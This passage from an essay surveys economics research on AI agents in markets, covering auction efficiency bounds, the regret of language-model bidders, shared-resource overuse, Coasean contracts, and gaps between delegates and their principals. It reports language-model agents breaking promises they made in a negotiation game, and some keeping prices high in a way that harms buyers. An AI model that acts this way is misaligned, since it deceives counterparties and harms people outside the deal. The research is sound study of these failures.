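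A stricter learning condition removes the efficiency loss. An agent has no swap regret if it wouldn't have gained from any rule of the form "whenever I bid x, bid y instead". Bob fails this test. When every agent passes it, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and Feldman and colleagues prove that all correlated equilibria of this auction are fully efficient. Under ordinary low regret, the seller's revenue can be as little as 26 per cent of the second-highest valuation. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves that when agents have no swap regret, revenue converges to nearly that full valuation, in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of possible bids.

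When bidders don't know each other's valuations, welfare can again be lost, even if the bidders are rational. Roughgarden and colleagues describe an auction in which one bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the other's anything from 0 to 2. In equilibrium, the weaker bidder bids more aggressively because it expects stiffer competition. With a valuation of 0.8 it bids about 0.46, while the stronger bidder with a valuation of 1 bids about 0.43 and loses. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, prove that when valuations are independent, the equilibrium of a first-price auction achieves, in the worst case, 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5 per cent, of the maximum welfare.

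That figure doesn't extend to all low-regret learners. Fixed valuations are a special case of independent ones, and even with fixed valuations, welfare under low-regret play can fall to 63 per cent, or to 81 per cent if no agent overbids.

| First-price auction | Bidders | Guaranteed share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One item, fixed valuations | Nash equilibrium, or no swap regret | 100% |
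| One item, fixed valuations | No regret and no overbidding | 81% |
| One item, fixed valuations | No regret | 63% |
| One item, hidden independent valuations | Equilibrium | 86.5% |
| One item, hidden correlated valuations | Equilibrium | 63% |
| Many items, no complements, fixed valuations | No regret | 63% |

Real bidders' valuations often change from one round to the next. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the welfare guarantees for low-regret learners to this case, where new valuations are drawn at random each round.

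### AI agents that bid for prompts

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026) apply the theory to a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. Each agent's valuation is its expected reward minus the cost of running the model. The researchers ask whether such a market would lose close to 37 per cent of the possible welfare.

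They prove that close competition raises the bound. Let M be the average valuation of the best agent for a prompt, and suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at αM or more. If the winning bid sometimes fell below αM, one of them could gain by bidding a little more in those cases. In equilibrium the winning bid is therefore at least αM, and since nobody bids above their valuation, the winner's valuation is too. The general argument then secures 63 per cent of whatever lies above that level, which gives a total of

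(1 − 1/e) + α/e

When α is 0.5, the guarantee is about 82 per cent. The guarantee is weaker when competition sometimes fails, but extra competitors make up for much of this. If two agents reach 90 per cent of M at least 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63 per cent. With four such agents it is 74 per cent, and with 16 it is 84 per cent.

To test this, Trivedi and colleagues used a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, code, reasoning and question answering, with scored answers from 110 models. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its record on similar prompts, and subtracted a cost proportional to its size. For this market, the theory guarantees at least 79.9 per cent of the maximum welfare.

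| How the market allocates prompts | Share of maximum welfare | Share on its worst group of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, equilibrium chosen to be bad | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each of 20 groups of prompts | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| One best model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |

The auction beats the fixed rules because a specialist can outbid the usual leader on just the prompts where the leader is weak. In these simulations, each model had its own estimate for every prompt, while the group rule used only the group's average.

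Smaller markets can lose more welfare. In one group of four models, a strong generalist faced three weaker, more specialised models. The winner bid 29 per cent below its valuation on average, and the market lost 5.1 per cent of welfare in the bad equilibrium. In a similar group with two generalists, the loss was only 0.8 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform could supply the missing competition by entering its own model.

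An algorithm calculated near-optimal bids on behalf of all 110 models, using the distribution of rivals' valuations within each group of prompts. The 99 per cent figure therefore applies to simulated bidders close to equilibrium, and deployed language models might bid quite differently. Trivedi and colleagues say that agents still learning to bid could do considerably worse or better than any equilibrium.

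The improved bound may not hold for low-regret learners either. Its proof relies on an agent raising its bid only when it would have bid low, and ordinary regret does not measure that kind of change. In the Alice and Bob example, both always value the item at 1 or more, yet the winning bid is below 1 in 37 per cent of rounds.

### Where low regret is not enough

Whether low regret leads to high welfare depends on the game. The unenforced swap of compute for storage is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent always earns 2 more by keeping its resource than by sending it. An agent that sends half of the time therefore has an average regret of 1 per round, and can bring that close to zero only by almost never sending. Two low-regret learners end up earning 8 each, although they would have earned 12 each if both had sent.

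The loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, if each agent gets 1,000 when both send and 1 when both keep, but each earns 1 more by keeping than by sending whatever the other does, low-regret learners would end up with 0.1 per cent of the maximum.

Two agents that always send each have a regret of 2, but they are better off than two agents with no regret. If agent B would stop sending as soon as agent A did, A is right to keep sending. Sending still adds to A's regret, because regret is calculated as if B's actions would have stayed the same. Low regret can therefore be a sign of short-sightedness in agents that meet repeatedly and can retaliate.

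In some markets, agents cannot all be expected to achieve low regret. Advertisers often use software that bids for them under a fixed budget or a target return on their spending. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study repeated second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder multiplies its valuation by a factor that it adjusts over time to stay within its limits. The paper proves that no computationally efficient procedure can guarantee every bidder low regret while respecting all the limits, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable can be solved efficiently. This holds even if one platform coordinates all the bidders.

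In the proof, a bidder whose factor keeps swinging must have high regret, so all bidders could have low regret only if their factors settled down. The settled factors would then give an equilibrium that is too hard to compute. In simulations with only three bidders and widely used algorithms, the factors cycled and every bidder's total regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

Yang and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and others on bidders who all adjust their factors by a standard gradient method. Even if the factors never converge, these bidders reach at least half of the maximum liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at what it can afford to pay. A platform may therefore be able to guarantee a good result for the market as a whole when it can't guarantee one for each advertiser.

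### Whether language models have low regret

Multiplicative weights has been proven to have low regret, but language models have not, so researchers have to measure their regret. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, had GPT-4 and other models choose repeatedly between actions. After each round, they showed the model the loss that every action would have produced. They prompted it to use this history but didn't mention regret. The researchers tested whether total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, which would mean that average regret was falling.

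The models' regret fell in most cases. It also fell when they played each other in six standard two-player games and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players, and it was often lower than that of two established no-regret algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the standard games, falling regret means that a model increasingly defects. The models saw only their own payoffs for each action, not the full payoff table, which may have made them less likely to recognise a chance to cooperate.

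GPT-4o improved slowly over longer runs. In 500 rounds with randomly drawn costs, its total regret grew roughly as T^0.85, where T is the number of rounds, compared with T^0.60 for one of the established algorithms. At those rates, ten times as many rounds would cut average regret by about 29 per cent for GPT-4o and 60 per cent for the algorithm. GPT-4o received only a summary of past costs in these runs, and in another test a summary led to much higher regret than the full history.

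Park and colleagues also found simple cases where GPT-4 seemed not to learn at all. In one, the better of two actions switched every round, with some noise in the losses. In another, an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model was more likely to choose and a loss of zero to the other. One of the two actions must then have an average loss of 5 or less, so a model can keep its regret low only by splitting its probability almost evenly between them. A model that puts 90 per cent on one action has an expected loss of 9. In both cases, the data were consistent with regret that never falls.

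These experiments gave the models more information than most bidders have. An agent that loses a sealed auction may never find out what a higher bid would have earned, so it has to try different bids to learn. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which language models explored too little when they saw only the result of their own choice.

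The evidence from auctions is less encouraging. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed no sign of learning over 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions. In the first-price auctions, the scaled distance between its bids and the optimal ones averaged 0.252 in both the first five and the last five rounds. This distance is not regret, and 15 rounds is few, but there is little reason to expect a bidder's regret to vanish when its errors stay the same. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models acted as sellers in an auction where buyers' preferences could suddenly change. Some bid at cost, which left them no profit, some gave up, and some adjusted too little after the change.

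In other cases, language models may depart from low-regret behaviour because they think ahead. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares them with standard no-regret algorithms as competing sellers. The algorithms converged to the Nash equilibrium price, while the language models settled into various patterns, and some kept prices high even when the cheapest seller would win every customer. A seller that expects its rivals to match any price cut has a reason to avoid one. Avoiding the cut would still increase its regret, because regret is calculated as if the rivals' prices stayed fixed. Yao and colleagues similarly found that language models tended to cooperate in a game where competing firms choose how much to produce. Cooperation between sellers usually harms buyers, so it doesn't necessarily raise total welfare.

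*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a condition that allows for foresight. If agents update their beliefs about each other correctly and eventually respond optimally to those beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But such a game can have both cooperative and wasteful equilibria, so this result alone guarantees little about welfare.

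Most direct measurements of regret come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries or from small open models, and newer models may do better. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimisation as unsolved for current language models. It proposes training models directly to minimise swap regret, but analyses only a very small model. Low swap regret is the condition that makes the auction with fixed valuations fully efficient.

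Fine-tuning can already reduce ordinary regret. In the 2025 study by Park, Chen and colleagues, a model attempted a task several times, and the researchers trained it on the attempts with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning. Repeating this improved three small open models and GPT-4o mini, and the gains carried over to tasks that differed in length, number of actions and description. Such training would bring an agent that bids in auctions closer to the low regret that the 63 per cent guarantee requires, but it would also teach the same agent to stop sending resources in an unenforced swap.

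## Externalities, side payments and contracts between learners

Regret depends only on an agent's own payoff, so an agent can have no regret and still greatly harm others. Such harm is an externality if no price or payment reflects it. The standard example is overuse of a shared resource.

### Overuse of a shared resource

Suppose two agents run jobs on the same machine, and each job is worth 12 minus the total number running, because every job slows down the rest. If both run three, each job is worth 6 and each agent gets 18. If A adds a fourth, the value of every job falls to 5, so A's payoff rises by 2 to 20 and B's falls by 3 to 15. B has the same reason to add a job. Once both run four, each gets 16, and neither can do better by changing only its own number of jobs.

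The loss grows with the number of agents, because each bears a smaller share of the slowdown it causes. Two agents achieve 89 per cent of the maximum (32 of 36). Ten selfish optimisers sharing the machine would achieve a third of the maximum if they could run fractions of a job.

When the resource regrows, today's use also affects tomorrow's supply. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, gives groups of language models this kind of resource, such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for the lake, which holds up to 100 fish. In each of 12 rounds the agents take as many as they want, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. The stock collapses if it falls below 5.

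Five agents that take ten fish each can keep doing so for all 12 rounds, for a total of 600. If they take 11 each, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth round with a total of 195. Yet each agent has a reason to take one extra fish. If only A does, the next round starts with 98 fish, and the group must catch two fewer to restore the stock. If all five share that cut equally, A gains one fish and loses 0.4, while the others lose 1.6 between them.

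Researchers studied the problem with reinforcement learners before language models could play such games. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) warn that agents trained only on their own rewards can do badly as a group, citing a 2017 study of common resources by Julien Perolat and colleagues. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the language models in GovSim sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

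*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model represented electricity users who had surplus power by day and needed power at night. They could store power privately, reduce their demand, and contribute to a shared reserve or draw on it, but they could not communicate. Each had instructions to maintain its own supply.

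All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than the most it could replenish in a round. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that level, all three overused the reserve. In the 20 per cent case, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21 per cent more than the maximum replenishment. By rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it replenishes fastest, so less was available later.

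Perfect optimisers would overuse the shared machine, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish optimisers would have sustained the reserve in this experiment if they valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now. The models behaved like less patient optimisers, which suggests that the loss came from how they had learned to act. The comparison is not quite even, because the optimisers' plans used the exact rules by which the reserve changes, while the models never saw how demand compared with the maximum replenishment.

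### The Coase theorem

The traditional remedy for an externality is a tax or subsidy, an approach economists associate with Arthur Pigou. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that the parties could often solve the problem themselves by bargaining. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) states the usual interpretation of what is now called the Coase theorem: rational agents will reach an efficient outcome on their own if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs. These costs must include enforcement, since a deal is worth little if either side can ignore it.

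Suppose an upstream firm earns 10q − q²/2 from making q units, and each unit causes pollution that costs a downstream firm 4.

| Units made | Upstream firm's profit | Cost to downstream firm | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best for the upstream firm) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 (best for the pair) | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 0 (best for the downstream firm) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the upstream firm has the right to pollute, it will make 10 units unless the downstream firm pays it to make fewer. Cutting output to 6 costs the upstream firm 8 and saves the downstream firm 16, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. If the downstream firm has a right to clean water, the upstream firm must buy permission to pollute. It will again make 6 units, for a payment between 24 and 42, so the right determines who pays whom but doesn't change output.

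Output can differ between the two cases if wealth affects how much a party is willing to pay, because each case leaves the firms with different amounts of money. Lü credits Leonid Hurwicz with showing that the stronger claim, that the final allocation is always the same, holds only if this wealth effect is ruled out. Lü also points out that unless the theory specifies how the parties bargain, there is no guarantee that they will reach an efficient allocation, even if one exists.

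### Bargaining while learning one's own payoffs

Textbook explanations of the theorem assume that each firm knows both firms' payoffs. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether the theorem still holds when the firms must learn these payoffs. They model the firms as players in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees a noisy payoff only for the action it chose. The upstream agent's average payoff depends only on its own action, while the downstream agent's depends on both agents' actions.

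Without property rights, the upstream agent learns which action is best for itself. Scheid and colleagues prove that if this agent has a single best action, and no joint optimum includes that action, low regret for the agent makes the total welfare loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the pollution example, the upstream agent would learn to make 10 units, and the pair would lose 8 in almost every round. Better learning by either agent would not help, because the loss comes from their incentives.

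With property rights, the downstream agent can offer the upstream agent a payment each round for a particular action. The smallest payment that works is the profit the upstream agent gives up, which is 8 for an output of 6. The downstream agent does not know this figure, so it repeats the same offer for many rounds and tracks how often the upstream agent accepts. If the upstream agent accepts often, it tries a lower payment, and if not, a higher one. It does this for every action and adds a small margin to each estimate. An ordinary bandit algorithm then learns which upstream action to pay for, and which action of its own to take, to leave the downstream agent best off.

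This self-interested search leads to the efficient outcome because the downstream agent can earn at most the joint payoff minus what the upstream agent could earn by ignoring it. The downstream agent cannot change what the upstream agent could earn that way, so it does best by maximizing the joint payoff. In the example, the downstream agent's costs fall from 40 to 32 (24 from pollution plus the payment of 8), and it keeps the whole gain.

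Convergence can be slow. When both agents use UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, Scheid and colleagues' upper limit on the total loss grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. At that rate, cutting the average loss per round tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. In their simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, the upstream agent moved from the action best for itself to the jointly best one once it could receive payments.

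The proof assumes that the downstream agent sees which action the upstream agent took and that the payment follows automatically. It also assumes a known range for the upstream agent's payoffs and a known limit on its regret during any stretch of constant offers. The limit on regret excludes hard bargaining, because an upstream agent that refused offers of 8 for long enough to convince the other that it needs 15 would have high regret while it was refusing. The theorem therefore holds when agents don't know their own payoffs, but the proof doesn't cover agents that hide what they know.

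Hidden information matters in practice too. Scheid and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. The study found that the Coase theorem failed there, partly because of strategic behaviour and unequal information.

### Contracts as changes to the game

In the unenforced swap of compute for storage, an agreement can change what is best for each agent. One possible agreement gives each agent a half share in the other's payoff. Another requires an agent that keeps its resource while the other sends to pay the other a fine of 4. The two agreements have the same effect.

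| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs with no agreement | Payoffs with either agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Keep | Send | 14 and 6 | 10 and 10 |
| Send | Keep | 6 and 14 | 10 and 10 |
| Keep | Keep | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |

Either agreement reverses the incentive, so sending always yields 2 more than keeping. Shares of just over a quarter, or a fine of just over 2, would be enough to make sending better.

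Agents still have to enter the agreement. Kölle and colleagues trained pairs of reinforcement learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared several ways of sharing rewards. When the rules always split rewards equally, the agents learned to cooperate. When sharing required both agents to agree each round, they learned to defect. When they could trade half shares in each other's rewards, they eventually cooperated, but only after a long training period in which they first drifted towards defection.

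The difference probably comes from how long the commitment lasts. An agent that decides each round whether to share can refuse in the same move in which it defects. A trade in shares lasts until both agents agree to reverse it.

Kölle and colleagues also tested a game in which apples grow only while a river is clean, and cleaning earns no reward. Two agents that chose their shares at the start of each episode learned to divide the work, with one cleaning while the other picked apples. The researchers could not tell whether the resulting level of reward was stable.

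Agents can also pay for specific behaviour. One market in *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) lets an agent name an action for another agent and pay it a fixed price for taking that action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this increased cooperation only when the price was negative, meaning that the agent taking the action paid 1.9 to the agent that had named it. The market therefore seems to have worked as a fine on defection.

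They also tested groups of up to 16 agents. In one setting, a refining agent can consume raw material for a reward of 0.02, or refine it, which earns the refiner nothing but lets another agent earn 5. Total rewards were highest when agents could trade either actions or shares. Without a market, independent learners never did better than the selfish equilibrium. But one algorithm, PPO, did worse in the market for actions, probably because the possible offers greatly increase the number of choices an agent has to learn about.

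*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives a general theory of such agreements. In its model, a contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the situation and what each agent does, and it can include a payment on signing. One agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, which changes the agents' rewards but leaves them free to choose any action.

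Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts provably achieves the highest possible total reward if all agents have full information, contracts can depend on every situation and action, and transfers of reward can be large enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. If the situation that follows a deviation always reveals who deviated, contracts need to depend only on how the situation changes.

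The proof starts from what each agent would get by refusing the contract. An agent will sign if the contract leaves it no worse off than refusing, so the proposer can keep the entire gain and does best by maximizing the total payoff. In the swap, B gets 8 without a contract. A can propose the fine of 4 plus a payment of 4 from B to A on signing. Both then send, and A ends up with 16 and B with 8. If B could also propose contracts, the two might disagree over how to divide the gain.

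In experiments with groups of two, four and eight reinforcement learners, a training method designed for contracts came close to or exceeded the total reward achieved by a single controller directing every agent. One test used a version of the apple-and-river game in which one agent can offer to pay another for each polluted square it cleans.

### Contracts that language models negotiate themselves

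In these experiments, the designers decided what form an agreement could take. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, instead let language models negotiate terms in conversation. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the green start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the two players can score at most 140 points together.

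In the main version, players cannot exchange chips. They can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can break these promises. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3, each played with a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, they earned an average of 77 per cent of the maximum, and both players reached the goal in 60 per cent of games. They broke 32 per cent of the promises that came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

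Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- **Squares, in code:** The players agree who will pay for which squares, and software transfers the chips automatically.
- **Squares, in words:** The agreement stays in natural language, and another model reads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covers the move.
- **Points, in code:** A player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software transfers them at the end.

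Contracts for squares, written in code, raised the average joint reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent without any contracts and 46 per cent with contracts written in words.

Contracts written in words and contracts written in code both covered an average of about 1.3 squares per player, so players usually needed further promises to finish. But players with contracts in words accepted only half as many of these promises as players with contracts in code (0.7 compared with 1.4 per game). When they refused, they usually cited the contract as a reason they did not need to trade, even though it was incomplete.

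Results were weakest on the 40 asymmetric boards, where Red can finish alone and Blue needs help. Without contracts, no model reached an outcome on any of these boards that was better for both players than not interacting. Contracts for squares, written in code, raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change Red's.

In a worked example of what they missed, Red can finish alone in six moves for 70 points, while Blue gets nothing. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves and Blue pays for two of Red's, Red ends with 75 points and Blue with 65. But 49 per cent of these contracts on asymmetric boards gave each player the same number of squares. In the example, if each pays for one of the other's moves, both end with 70 points, so Blue gets the whole gain and Red has no reason to sign. The uneven contract may require Red to change its route to cross two blue squares, and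 Wyse and colleagues suggest that models struggle to plan a contract and a new route together.

Most of this loss looks avoidable, because the players could see the board and knew the scoring, and software enforced the contracts. But these are older models, and newer ones may well find the deals they missed. All but GPT-4.1 also played each board only once with each kind of contract, and players couldn't build a reputation because each game was separate.

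### Whether AI agents will make bargaining nearly costless

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance have mostly required human labour, and agents may be able to do all of this at very low marginal cost. An agent can also conduct many negotiations at once and start them long before its principal needs a deal.

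They do not conclude that markets will therefore be efficient. Lower transaction costs can even create externalities. For example, when an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive so many that they find it harder to choose the right candidate.

Making bargaining easier also doesn't reveal hidden valuations, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies even if communication is effortless. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to elicit their users' preferences more accurately, but also to withhold some of that information from sellers to get better prices, and a more capable agent may be better at both.

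Enforcement is a separate problem, as the broken promises in CT-Bench show. Wyse and colleagues point out that reputation may be a weak safeguard for AI agents, since someone can create them or shut them down at will.

Agreements among many parties are also difficult because each party may prefer to let the others make the sacrifice. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that can replace workers with AI. Workers spend part of their wages on the firms' products, so every replacement reduces demand for all the firms.

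In the paper's illustrative example, there are seven firms, and a task costs 100 with a worker and 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income and would have spent half of the income they lose on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore costs the firms 35 in revenue, but the firm that automates it loses only a seventh of that, or 5. Integration also becomes more expensive as a firm automates more. Each firm does best by automating 65 per cent of its tasks, whatever the others do, but all of them would earn more if they all stopped at 35 per cent.

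The table shows how much each firm gains per task, compared with when no firm automates, if some of the firms sign a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit.

| Firms in the agreement | Automation by members | Automation by outsiders | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | – | 1.6 |
| Six | 40% | 65% | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All seven | 35% | – | 6.1 | – |

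Every firm prefers the full agreement to none, but a firm does even better if it stays out while the other six sign. The profit formula implies that a firm's gain from leaving an agreement of M members is proportional to (M − 1)(M − 3), if the remaining members then choose what is best for themselves. Leaving is therefore profitable whenever the agreement has more than three members, even if bargaining is free and the contract is perfectly enforceable.

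Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict this, since it also covers large groups, but in their model a single veto cancels the contract. A firm would therefore compare the 6.1 it gets by signing with the 1.6 it gets without an agreement, and it would sign. If the firms can negotiate again after one refuses, the other six get 4.8 each by signing without it and only 1.6 by giving up, so they will probably go ahead. The firm that refused then gets 9.1. Because easier bargaining helps firms reach a second agreement, it may make the first one harder to reach.

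Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe other obstacles to such a deal. Firms cannot easily verify how much their rivals have automated, and punishing a rival later cannot undo its automation. Giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with their employer would not be enough either, because most of the lost revenue falls on rival firms that take no part in that negotiation. The size of the problem depends on a deliberately simple model, and the externality disappears if displaced workers recover all their income. But the firms in the model already optimise perfectly, so better-trained agents would not remove the loss.

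### What institutions can supply

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that institutions already supply some of the missing conditions for people and could do so for AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues propose verified digital identities, combined with credentials and a record of past conduct, so that an agent cannot escape a bad reputation by changing its name. Software can also enforce agreements about anything it can observe, as it did in CT-Bench.

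When there are too many parties for a voluntary agreement, an authority can charge each of them for the harm it causes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that a tax on each automated task, equal to the revenue that task costs rival firms (30 in the example), would lead every firm to choose the efficient rate of 35 per cent. If the authority returned the money to the firms in equal lump sums, each would gain 6.1, the same as under the full agreement. Unlike a rival firm, a tax authority can demand payroll and procurement records.

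The operator of a shared machine can do the same on a smaller scale. In the example at the start of this section, a charge of 3 per job would lead each agent to run three jobs, and neither would need to know anything about the other. The operator needs a good estimate of the harm, which may be hard to get if agents have a reason to misstate it. Shahidi and colleagues describe a charge of this kind that is already in use. The internet company Cloudflare lets website owners bill AI agents for visiting their pages, so those who cause the extra traffic bear some of its cost.

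Communities have also sustained shared resources without an outside authority. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work, describe how members monitored each other and imposed gradually harsher penalties. Language models have been less successful. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes an earlier experiment, SanctSim, in which agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models opted out of punishment and contributed less than other models, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's.

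In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim discuss rules for their fishery, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine members for taking too much, transfer fish between them or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted them down. Some of these votes may have been rational, since a member has little reason to support its own removal. Giving the agents more time to reason and giving the group a stock of resources at the start each helped somewhat.

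## The agent's objective and the welfare of the person it represents

An AI agent usually acts for a person or company, its principal, and its objective is at best a good estimate of what the principal wants. If the estimate is wrong, agents can make every trade that is worthwhile by their own objectives and still miss trades that would benefit their principals.

### Efficient for the agents, inefficient for their principals

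Suppose Ana owns a bicycle that is worth 70 to her and 68 to Ben, but Ben's agent estimates that it is worth 73 to him. Ana's agent knows her valuation, and the two agents agree on a price of 72. The sale is efficient by the agents' valuations, because the bicycle goes to the side that values it more, but it is inefficient by the principals' valuations. Ben has paid 72 for something worth 68 to him, and if he sold it back to Ana for 69, both would be better off than if he kept it.

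A mistake in the other direction can prevent a good trade. If the bicycle is worth 75 to Ben but his agent estimates 69, the agents see nothing to gain and don't trade. A sale at 72 would have left Ben better off by 3 and Ana by 2.

| Ben's valuation | His agent's estimate | Result | Ben's gain | Ana's gain | Joint surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 73 | Sale at 72 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 69 | No sale | 0 | 0 | 5 |
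| 75 | 80 | Sale at 72 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The mistake in the last row loses no surplus, although Ben's agent would have been willing to overpay. When only one agent is mistaken, the lost surplus is never larger than the mistake, because the agents make the wrong decision only if the true valuations differ by less than the mistake. But small mistakes can add up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with individually, which multiplies systematic errors as well as gains.

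### Perrier's version of the first welfare theorem

The classical theorem assumes that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare counts. Perrier restates the theorem for economies in which AI systems make some of the choices.

The restatement first specifies who counts by giving every AI system one of four labels. A tool makes no choices and has no welfare. A delegate chooses for a principal, and only the principal's welfare counts. An agent, in Perrier's sense, counts because it makes self-directed decisions, and a welfare subject counts on moral grounds such as sentience. Humans always count. Perrier does not claim that any current system has welfare, and a system can be a highly skilled negotiator without counting. An allocation that is efficient under one set of labels may be inefficient under another.

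The next element is the gap between a delegate's objective U and its principal's welfare W. For each bundle z that the delegate could choose, the gap is

D(z) = U(z) − W(z)

This subtraction only makes sense if U and W are on the same scale, such as money. In the first row of the table, D is 5 if Ben's agent buys the bicycle and 0 if it doesn't. When one delegate hires another, D is the gap between the last delegate's objective and the original principal's welfare. If Ben's assistant overrates the bicycle by 5 and the bargaining agent it hires marks the estimate down by 3, the final gap is 2.

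Perrier proves that a competitive equilibrium is efficient for everyone who counts under seven conditions:

- The labels are settled before trade begins.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
- Each delegate either has the same objective as its principal or has a gap that is "internalised", as explained below.
- Nobody can manipulate the beliefs or preferences of those who count without paying for it or facing rules against it.
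- Prices or institutions cover the quality, origin, liability and alignment of whatever is traded.
- Everyone takes prices as given, and those who count get the best bundle they can afford.
- Welfare is continuous and locally nonsatiated.

The proof is the classical one, applied to bundles that include rights as well as goods. A delegate's purchases are charged to its principal's budget, so the sums count each purchase exactly once. If every AI system is a tool, rights are fixed, and verification is complete, the result is the ordinary first welfare theorem.

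### How much the restatement adds

The condition on delegates assumes that one already knows most of what one would want to find out. A gap counts as internalised if some extra charge to the principal's budget leads the delegate to choose a bundle that is among the best for its principal. Such a charge always exists in principle, because if the charge for each bundle z equals D(z), the delegate maximises U − D, which is W. For Ben's agent, the charge for buying the bicycle would be 5. But anyone who knew that 5 was the right charge could have told the agent that the bicycle was worth 68.

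When the condition holds, delegates choose as their principals would, so the classical proof of efficiency applies. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to expect markets of imperfect delegates to be efficient. It also doesn't show that they are inefficient. Perrier says explicitly that when the condition fails, the proof only stops guaranteeing efficiency, and in the table's example of a harmless mistake, the outcome is still efficient.

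Perrier also accepts that bad delegates, manipulation and poor verification are familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them much more common. The theorem is most useful as a checklist of conditions. If a market reaches equilibrium and still leaves people with unrealised gains, at least one condition must have failed, and the remedy depends on which one. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of the reward model when a delegate has a faulty objective, and a corrective price or regulation when a firm manipulates its customers.

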